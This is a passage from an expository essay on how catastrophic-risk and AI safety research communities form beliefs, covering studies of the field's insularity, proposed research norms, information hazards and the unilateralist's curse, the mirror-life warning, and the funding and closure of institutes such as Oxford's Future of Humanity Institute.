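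Experiments with people have produced mixed results on whether less connected groups solve problems better. In 2008 Winter Mason and colleagues found that some less connected groups did better on a harder problem. In 2012 Mason and Duncan Watts asked groups to search for oil on an imaginary map, and the groups whose networks spread information fastest did best.

Nobody has tested the model on catastrophic risk researchers. It fits AI safety best, because researchers there can run many experiments and choose between competing methods. It fits extinction forecasts poorly, because every trial in the model gives a clear result and these forecasts do not. The model is a weak reason to slow down publication, but it is sensible to use it to support funding a few people on an unpopular method when the evidence against that method is thin, as Kitcher's argument about dividing effort also suggests.

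### The study of AI safety's forums, forecasts and prizes

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the AI safety community together. It focuses on four of them: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed said in an episode of the podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that she and her colleagues began in 2022 by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived philanthropy funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

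"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose recruitment and research strengthen each other. Its example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. The student then takes a job building language models and reads research from the same forums in their spare time. Because the student's reading, career plans and research all come from one community, any mistake the community has made may appear in all three, and the student may take the repetition for confirmation.

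According to Ahmed, most of the people the team studied had backgrounds in computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they tended to read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by building a separate system for sharing ideas, and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Sharing work quickly is useful when AI changes every month, but it also gives a mistaken result more time to spread before anyone outside the community examines it.

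In an interview for Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said the team had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism, or to play it down. There may be innocent reasons for this, such as avoiding a label that people misunderstand, but it makes double-counting more likely because readers can't tell that two apparently separate sources have a common origin.

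The community's members also work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas can reach the public in several ways. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a similar pattern in a selected set of AI safety publications, where researchers with mixed credentials link universities to companies. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI came from AI safety, and worried that readers would take the views of this group for a consensus among AI experts. The estimate is rough, and the lists don't measure how widely AI experts share those views.

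The study gives good reasons to suspect that the community's opinions are not independent, but it did not measure the overlap. It also did not compare AI safety with an established science. Particle physicists also share textbooks, jargon and conferences, and that alone is not usually taken as evidence that they are wrong. Starting from one funder's grants may have led the team to the most closely connected part of the field.

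The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix that they wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had discouraged some contributors from writing about power or had found their papers too negative. Their reason is understandable, but reviewers who share an author's outlook may miss the same mistakes, which is the danger the study describes in AI safety. The team was also working on a second project at the time, about the working practices of alignment specialists, according to an announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

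### A proposed code of research norms

Keivan Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, responded to the study in July 2026 with a proposed code of conduct. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes Ahmed and colleagues to have found heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and wants to add checks that outsiders can carry out. The code has eight duties:

1. Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models.
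2. Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Make no claim stronger than the evidence supports.
4. Commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim.
5. Keep datasets and models available in permanent, labelled versions.
6. Have critics try to break the result, and publish what they find.
7. Keep an up-to-date list of what is uncertain.
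8. Separate conjecture from fact, with help from devil's advocates and other disciplines.

More duties apply when the stakes are higher. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. All eight duties apply to claims used to justify releasing an AI system or making a government decision, with exceptions for dangerous information. To discourage superficial compliance, Navaie proposes random checks of published data and code, and a lottery to choose which important claims an outside team must test.

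The fourth duty addresses deference most directly, because one competent outside check can be worth more than hundreds of endorsements from colleagues who trust the original team. But such checks work only for claims that someone can retest, which include experimental results on language models but not forecasts of extinction. Researchers could also replicate one another's experiments while sharing a mistaken view of which experiments matter. Navaie cites a 2025 critique by Williams, who warned that stylistic conformity and deference to status could suppress radically new ideas and proposed redesigning the whole research system. Navaie considers the two approaches complementary.

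Navaie offers two small pieces of evidence that the code is needed. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie infers that such checks can't be common, since the confidence interval for their frequency runs from 0% to 28%. But one person scored all ten papers, and a new paper can't cite a replication that other researchers haven't attempted yet. The pilot therefore shows that authors rarely obtain outside checks before publication, but it doesn't measure how often those checks happen afterwards.

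The other piece of evidence is an audit that scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on every duty. A second person scored three of the papers and gave the same score in 83% of cases, which suggests that other people can apply the scoring system. Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group of papers, but the published group averages range from 0 to 1, and the average across the eight papers is about 0.6. A score of 1 means that the team checked its own work thoroughly without outside help. The papers did score zero on full reporting and on structured lists of uncertainties. The code's eighth duty concerns bias and conjecture, but the audit scores it on how clearly a paper explains what its results mean for decisions.

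Navaie does not name any journal, funder or laboratory that has adopted the code, and proposes a trial of adoption only as the last of four future stages of testing. If only one company accepted hostile checks, it would bear costs that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences make the checks a condition of publication, that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for them, and that regulators build them into existing rules. Navaie acknowledges that it is still unknown whether papers that follow the code are more reliable.

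### The argument within effective altruism

Effective altruists disagree about how far people should defer. Gregory Lewis made a strong case for deference in a 2017 essay, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He argued that if many people have considered a question with equal care and ability, none of them should think an opinion more accurate just because it is their own. They should instead try to believe what the relevant experts would conclude together. Deferring also saves time. Someone who runs a research office or raises money may do useful work without a personal theory of how AI could go wrong, a possibility that the forum post on AI safety outreach also raises.

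Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017. He argued that institutions sometimes fail in ways outsiders can recognise, because people inside them have little incentive to act on what they know. One of his examples was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he had considered much too tight before the bank changed course. His judgement was less independent than it looks, since he was agreeing with economists who had already criticised the bank, but the example does show that people who defer still have to choose whom to believe.

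The choice of which group to defer to matters a great deal for extinction, because the tournament's specialists and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the risk from AI. A person can't make that choice by deference alone, and has little to go on without understanding any of the arguments.

A better argument for independent judgement is that it gives the group more evidence. In an information cascade, each person does well to follow the others, but the group loses whatever evidence they keep to themselves. Somebody has to examine the arguments and report what they find, even if that person would be wise to act on the majority view. This applies most strongly to researchers, whose job is to add evidence, and much less to an office manager or a small donor.

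In a 2021 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a way to combine the two approaches. In a "minimal-trust investigation", a person examines one claim in depth while taking as little as possible on trust. Occasional investigations of this kind help them judge how far to trust the same sources on claims they haven't checked. A few checks give only a rough answer. If someone checks ten randomly chosen claims and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 59 checks with no serious errors. A group that shared the work and published its findings could manage this more easily than one person.

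Neither side has measured whether people who defer do better work or make better decisions about catastrophic risk. The tournament provides some indirect evidence. If its specialists and superforecasters had regarded each other as equally good judges, as Lewis's argument implies they ought to, their estimates should have moved close together. The estimates hardly converged, so the two groups did not defer too much to each other, though people could still have deferred too much within their own group.

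A survey could investigate how much of the apparent consensus among researchers comes from deference by asking each person for two numbers, their independent impression and their overall belief. If the independent impressions varied widely and the overall beliefs did not, deference would account for much of the consensus. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked only for independent impressions. The 2008 Oxford poll asked for people's best guesses, which could have been either.

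## Norms on dangerous information and acting alone

Researchers can stop opinions from being copied from one person to the next by publishing the evidence behind them. In this field, though, some evidence could help people cause the disaster it concerns. Many researchers therefore accept limits on openness that would seem odd in most sciences, and a small literature discusses who should decide when information is too dangerous to release.

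### Harm from true information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It first classifies these hazards by how the information reaches people.

| Hazard | What people pick up | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Exact details | A child learns the code to the biscuit cupboard |
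| Idea | A general idea, without details | A café copies a rival's scheme of selling coffee by subscription |
| Attention | Notice of something already public | A columnist praises a quiet beach that is on every map, and crowds arrive |
| Template | An example to imitate | A boy picks up an older cousin's table manners |
| Signalling | A hint about the person communicating | A scholar avoids a subject popular with cranks for fear of looking like one |
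| Evocation | A vivid way of putting something | A lively description of a spider upsets a reader who could cope with a dry one |

The paper's other classification is by the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|
| A rival or enemy gains | Another applicant knows more and gets the job |
| Markets or social norms suffer | Buyers can't tell good used cars from bad, so they offer little and owners of good cars don't sell |
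| People reason worse | A conceited person does well in a trivia quiz and becomes more conceited |
| People lose something they value | A relative gives away the result of a football match that someone planned to watch later |
| Information systems fail or serve a bad purpose | A badly designed email program makes it easy to send a private reply to every contact |
| Progress creates new abilities | Better loudspeakers lead to noisier neighbours |

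Data, idea and attention hazards matter most for catastrophic risks. A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is a data hazard, while the knowledge that such a weapon works is an idea hazard, because it can encourage another country to build one. Attention hazards are especially awkward for this field because somebody who wants to do harm has countless methods to consider, and researchers who publish a list of humanity's worst vulnerabilities shorten the search. Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

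Bostrom thought that the right response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so large, and that some hazards call for more information rather than secrecy. His typology helps people notice a danger, but he did not estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so it doesn't give them a way to decide whether to publish.

*We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a forum post on biological risks, distinguishes bad actors from careless ones. Keeping quiet about a dangerous idea may keep it from malicious people, but it also leaves well-meaning people unaware that their work is dangerous.

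### The most optimistic judge decides

Suppose 20 people each hold a finding that would do more harm than good if it got out. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them releases it. For *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance of release is

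1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| People able to release | Chance that at least one does, if each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero acts. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

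The group in the model is biased only because the highest estimate determines what it does, as in an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overrated the prize. Nobody is selfish, and individual errors are as likely to be too low as too high. With 20 people, the highest estimate is on average almost 1.9 standard deviations too high. The effect is weaker if people tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always make the same error, the chance of release is only 5%. Colleagues with similar training would probably fall somewhere between that extreme and fully independent errors.

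There are possible examples from history. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate. Bostrom and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

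Keeping a dangerous idea secret does not stop someone else from having it and publishing it. TIME reported that the geneticist George Church told a panel he had kept one idea secret for a decade for ethical reasons, and that another researcher then brought him the same idea with plans to publish it.

### Letting the group decide

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole is no longer biased. They suggest three ways to do this.

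The simplest way to avoid acting alone is to share evidence and arguments and try to agree. But the people involved may not know of one another, and telling the others may spread the dangerous information.

People can also correct their own judgement without talking to anyone. If a researcher's decision to publish makes a difference, everyone else must have decided against it, and the researcher should count their restraint as evidence. Suppose the values of possible actions have a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in estimating them. If only one person can act, they should go ahead when their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. In practice, few people could do this calculation, and the others' silence may mean either that they decided against publishing or that they never made the discovery.

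The third way is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Unlike someone who adopts the group's beliefs, a dissenter can then keep arguing. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance of a wrong release among the 20 people from 64% to 5%. More realistic rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or to imagine how such a vote would go. If the 20 people's errors were independent, a majority would wrongly favour release less than once in a billion cases, though real colleagues would share too many assumptions to be that reliable.

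A milder rule would be to release the information only if a second holder independently agrees. That reduces the chance of release from 64% to 26%, and requiring a third holder to agree as well reduces it to about 8%.

Deciding who should have a vote is harder. Limiting the vote to people able to act may favour enthusiasts, since those who thought the idea was bad may never have acquired the means. It could also leave millions of affected people without a say. National laws don't solve the problem when several countries could act, because the most permissive one can still allow the action. A norm among researchers cannot restrain a government that rejects it, and whether other states may then act pre-emptively is a political question.

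A group can also wrongly withhold a finding. If releasing it would be good, but all 20 members must consent and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them blocks it. In the paper's example from Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Giving every reviewer a veto over publication would replace a bias towards release with an equally large bias towards secrecy. The principle of conformity also applies to people who are alone in objecting to release.

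One objection to deferring to the group is that progress has often depended on people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority. They suspect that this matters less now because science rewards originality enough, but they offer no data. Specialists told David Manheim that they feared for their reputations if they discussed extreme pandemics, which suggests that the pressure to keep quiet is still strong on some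 subjects.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules are either left-handed or right-handed, and living things almost always use the same versions. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite versions. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that such bacteria might escape the immune defences and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and cause lethal infections in people and many other species.

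The idea that mirror life could be dangerous was already public. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that chemists at Purdue University briefly raised the danger after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and that *Wired* wrote about it in 2010. Few biologists took the danger seriously. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who attended, recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

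In the same year, the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has close links to effective altruism, began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt became alarmed and in February 2022 took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists with the same hope. By late 2023 a growing group was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Some members had reason to want a flaw found because they had hoped to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, for example, had shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology.

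The group privately notified officials before publishing. Relman briefed the White House and the National Security Agency, and others met American science funders, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that Glass explained the danger at a meeting of a synthetic biology security committee, whose members had to keep it to themselves for a few more weeks. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published the article and a 299-page technical report.

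The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* explains the decision to go public. It accepts that publication would draw attention to a destructive possibility and that this is not always wise. But it argues that if nobody objected, well-meaning scientists would probably end up creating mirror bacteria, because many hoped to, funders had supported them, and they could not avoid a danger they did not know about.

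Their second reason concerned deliberate misuse. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take many skilled people and a large budget, an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. A malicious group would therefore learn very little it could use soon, while scientists and funders who knew of the risk could avoid helping such a group by accident. The obstacles would shrink as technology advanced, so it was better to start the discussion early.

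In Bostrom's terms, the warning created an attention hazard to reduce the danger from careless actors. This reasoning seems sound for a technology that is years away and needs many cooperative experts, but it would not justify publishing a method that one person could use next week. It also depends on how difficult the obstacles are, which the signatories did not all agree on. Zadeh reports that Church, one of the signatories, later said "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

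The unilateralist's curse applies to making mirror bacteria as well as to writing about them. Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells, but Zimmer (2024), reporting the warning in the *New York Times*, noted that it was still unclear how to stop others. The *Science* article recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe, that funders refuse to support such work, and that governments consider controls on some of the steps towards it. It recommended no new limits on most research into mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful in medicine.

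### What followed in 2025 and 2026

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. The signatories had invited criticism and planned meetings that year in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine their findings. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes another meeting, held in Washington that October, of scientists, biosafety officers, ethicists and congressional staff.

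Institutions responded within about 18 months. According to Ornes, UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders announced they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks. BBC Science Focus said it knew of no group actively trying to make mirror organisms. The wider public hardly reacted, which shocked Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard Glass's early briefing.

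Publication also allowed other scientists to disagree. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that researchers should not confuse them with mirror molecules. Zhu wants to develop mirror versions of ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, because they might produce medicines more efficiently. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted the discussion to continue.

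Other critics point out that some sugars exist in nature in both forms and that immune systems can recognise both. Experiments with mirror molecules could test part of the argument without making an organism. Testing how a living mirror bacterium would spread is much harder to do safely, so the warning may never be tested decisively. Esvelt says that nobody has seriously challenged the central claim, but it covers many fields and critics have had little time to challenge it.

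Some of the original caution was lost in retelling. The *Science* article described "unprecedented risks" and called its analysis "necessarily uncertain". *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, February 2026) described the article as a warning of an existential risk to humanity.

### The price of secrecy

When researchers withhold an argument, other people can't check its reasoning for mistakes and can only accept or reject the conclusion. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem when discussing the mirror life report. One wrote that biosecurity could feel "cloaked in secrecy", which made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the risks were, and welcomed one extreme case that people could discuss in detail. Another, who had heard little about biosecurity, couldn't tell whether researchers were neglecting the field or keeping quiet about it.

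Secrecy also gives power to those who keep the secrets. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders, who unsurprisingly consider publication dangerous. Kantrowitz thought that openness benefits even a country's military strength, at least in peacetime. In catastrophic risk research, someone who says "I know of something worse, but I can't tell you" may be right, but others can't hold them to account if they are wrong.

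One compromise is to show a dangerous argument to a few trusted reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the information.

| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 | 4% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 26% |

If a leak would do little immediate harm, as the mirror life group believed, wide consultation makes sense. If the information is a usable recipe, a small panel is safer, but outsiders should trust its verdict less. The choice of reviewers matters as much as their number. The 2019 workshop had about 30 participants and still lacked the expertise to see the main objection. Reviewers should include people who would gain if the alarm proved false, and some who do not depend on the funder that raised it. In the mirror life case, Open Philanthropy paid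 for Esvelt's early work, supported the technical report and helps fund the organisation that now coordinates work on the risk.

After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice on them. Screening helps only if authors can't take a rejected paper to a journal outside the agreement or post it online.

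Staged disclosure means sharing information with gradually more people, as the mirror life group did over nearly three years. Privacy at the start can improve criticism as well as safety. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. But the people who start the process also choose whom to admit and when to stop. If the mirror life group had decided not to publish, outsiders could not have checked that decision.

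Biologists faced the same choice in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts how they suspended some experiments in 1974, before anyone had come to harm, and agreed safety guidelines the following year at a conference at Asilomar, California. Researchers appear to have observed the moratorium. But the conference was attended by about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and its agenda left out biological warfare. Critics have asked whether the scientists were mainly trying to avoid stricter outside regulation.

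Bostrom suggested bringing outsiders into decisions about which research to promote or impede, because scholars tend to favour their own fields. He also described a case for almost unlimited openness that itself rests on an information hazard: norms of honest reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception may make the next one easier to excuse. This is a good reason to require anyone who wants to withhold something to justify doing so to reviewers they did not choose, and to set a date for reconsidering the decision.

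## Institutes, funders and places to publish

Reviews, replications and long consultations need people employed to do them. Jehn and colleagues found that many of the field's most prolific authors worked at just four organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how people could eat after a global catastrophe. The Oxford institute, the oldest of the four, no longer exists.

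### How the Oxford institute grew

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of the institute, though Sandberg, who was a researcher there, warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. James Martin, a technology author who believed that humanity faced a "make or break century", funded the institute through the Oxford school now named after him, at first for three years. The topic lacked the prestige, track record and clear home in one discipline that academic funders usually want. The Faculty of Philosophy became the institute's host.

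In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they took on some less relevant work to bring in money. Their first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. By July 2007, less than two years after opening, the institute had produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books. But Sandberg quotes a comment that the researchers had to chase academic grants because they lacked private money, and that the scattered work that resulted could put off the private donors who might have freed them from relying on grants.

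Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on artificial intelligence kept growing and became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), whose success brought the Future of Humanity Institute much more money. Just before the Covid-19 pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. It had set up teams on biosafety and AI governance, a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students.

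### Why it closed

The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The institute's employment policy made a long hiring freeze especially damaging, because it relied on new recruits to replace staff whose contracts ended. Dismissing staff at Oxford was nearly impossible, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual people. Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts when hiring stopped, that rate would have left about 12 of them three years later. The actual decline was less regular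 than this calculation suggests.

The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement blamed the closure on "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. According to Sandberg, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Oxford gave no reason for the closure, but called it a difficult decision, praised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

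Sandberg also admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would read its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions make the account more credible, though they also suggest that the faculty may have had grievances it never published. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* calls the institute one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world", and a faculty with ordinary rules may have found both qualities hard to manage.

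### Who paid

Sandberg's report gives these main sources of the Oxford institute's money.

| Years | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's technology programme | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
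| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After *Superintelligence* | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Amlin wanted help because insurers across the industry used the same few models of catastrophe risk, so a flaw in one model could hurt them all at once. The project ended in 2015 with a system for scoring that danger, which was useful to the company but only loosely connected to the institute's main interests.

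Open Philanthropy's two grants came to about three and a half times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the institute's first decade. *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Open Philanthropy had given over $20 million by July 2022 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly $250,000. Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the faculty could process few new appointments and then stopped them altogether. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

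In 2022 the field seemed to be gaining a second very large donor. The FTX Future Fund announced in February that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX's creditors might also try to recover money that organisations had already received.

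That left the field relying heavily on Open Philanthropy again. The foundation's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and set out to manage other donors' money as well. More donors would make the field less vulnerable to the loss of one, but they will add little variety to what gets funded if they all rely on the same staff to choose grants. Some critics argue that large donors bias the field's agenda.

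### Cambridge, an independent institute and Stockholm

The Cambridge centre grew partly out of the Oxford one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became the centre's founding executive director. The centre also has a university host, and in 2023 Cambridge brought it into a larger Institute for Technology and Humanity. *Afterword* (Beard, 2023) describes the centre's "Science of Global Risk" programme, which aims to develop a systematic way to identify, understand and reduce such risks. A 2020 conference under that programme led to many chapters in a textbook.

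Members of the Cambridge centre's wider community have also applied forecasting methods to their own field. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which participants wrote and evaluated stories about how the field might develop. The organisers concluded that the community needed ways to resolve conflicts and to judge whether it was making progress. An institute in this field can't show which catastrophes it has prevented, so its donors have to judge it by its papers, meetings and influence on policy.

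Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which has no university host. This means no faculty can freeze its hiring, but the institute can't award degrees or offer university posts. Baum is one of the two most published authors in Jehn and colleagues' data. The other, David Denkenberger, listed the University of Alaska, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and ALLFED as his employers on a single 2020 paper. Counting institutes therefore exaggerates the number of separate research groups.

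The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm works mainly by publishing reports. One from 2015, on 12 risks to civilisation, included a bibliography that later researchers built on. The latest, from December 2025, covers climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and asteroids. According to a summary by the World Academy of Art and Science, one of the report's main criticisms is that countries coordinate their response to asteroids but have nothing comparable for tipping points in the Earth's climate and ecosystems, which are the higher risk. The contributors included the heads of two research organisations that work in Africa, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). Commissioning reports lets a foundation draw on a wide range of people without employing them, but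 it doesn't give young researchers a career.

Oxford lost another centre in 2025, when the Global Priorities Institute closed. It had studied how to do the most good and had shared a building with Bostrom's institute. Forethought, whose researchers criticised maxipok, opened in its present form that year as an independent organisation. These changes, along with the AI governance team's departure in 2021, have moved some of the field's work out of universities. A host has less power to stop work done outside a university, but fewer colleagues from other disciplines are nearby to question it.

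### Why scientists play safe

The Oxford institute's early difficulty in finding suitable grants fits a wider argument about science. Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, distinguishes cold searches, in which people work methodically through possibilities close to what they already believe, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. Asked what comes after 1, 3, 5, 7, most people say 9. Someone searching hot is more likely to try 11, which is correct if the list is 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2, which is correct if the list is the decimal digits of 359/2645.

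Currie defines a community's creativity by how widely it searches, which can differ from how adventurous its members are. Cautious researchers who start from very different beliefs may together search more widely than bold ones who all start from the same beliefs. Kitcher saw the same benefit in dividing effort among methods.

Currie, drawing on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists depend on their peers for jobs, publications and grants. Funders want clear goals in advance, so open-ended work is hard to fund. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there. Only 3–4% of doctoral students in Britain will get a permanent university post, so young scientists have good reason to choose safe topics. Interdisciplinary papers often end up in less prestigious journals, and just taking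 a radical idea seriously can damage a scientist's reputation.

Caution suits many sciences, but Currie thinks it suits existential risk badly, for several reasons:

- Many of the events have no precedent.
- They involve systems that affect one another and are open to outside shocks, which makes it hard to study any part alone.
- Researchers don't know all the possible sources of danger or which questions will prove fruitful.
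- The public may overreact to a warning, or lose faith after several warnings come to nothing.

Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives encourage the kind of work its problems require. Possible reforms include grants for exploratory research and journals that publish any methodologically sound result, however surprising or dull. Currie doesn't claim to know which reforms would work, and adds that experiments with funding should come with safety nets because they put scientists' livelihoods at risk.

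Currie's argument is informal, and does not measure how cold any science is or show that more creative communities have understood risks better. A hot search also helps only if people can recognise a good answer, which is particularly difficult in this field because feedback about catastrophes is scarce. Currie's partial reply is that palaeontologists and archaeologists also study unrepeatable events, and succeed by speculating freely, combining many kinds of evidence and turning their stories about the past into testable hypotheses. That works for a question such as how an eruption would affect harvests, but it is harder to see how it would work for questions about the goals of a future superintelligence.

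The Oxford institute tried to provide the conditions Currie wanted. It tolerated eccentrics, ignored credentials where it could and held few meetings except to discuss ideas. Currie lists centralised funding among the causes of caution, but the institute's largest donor was its least restrictive. One adventurous donor can pay for research that a committee would reject, but several donors with different tastes would probably fund a wider range of work.

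### Seven questions for the field

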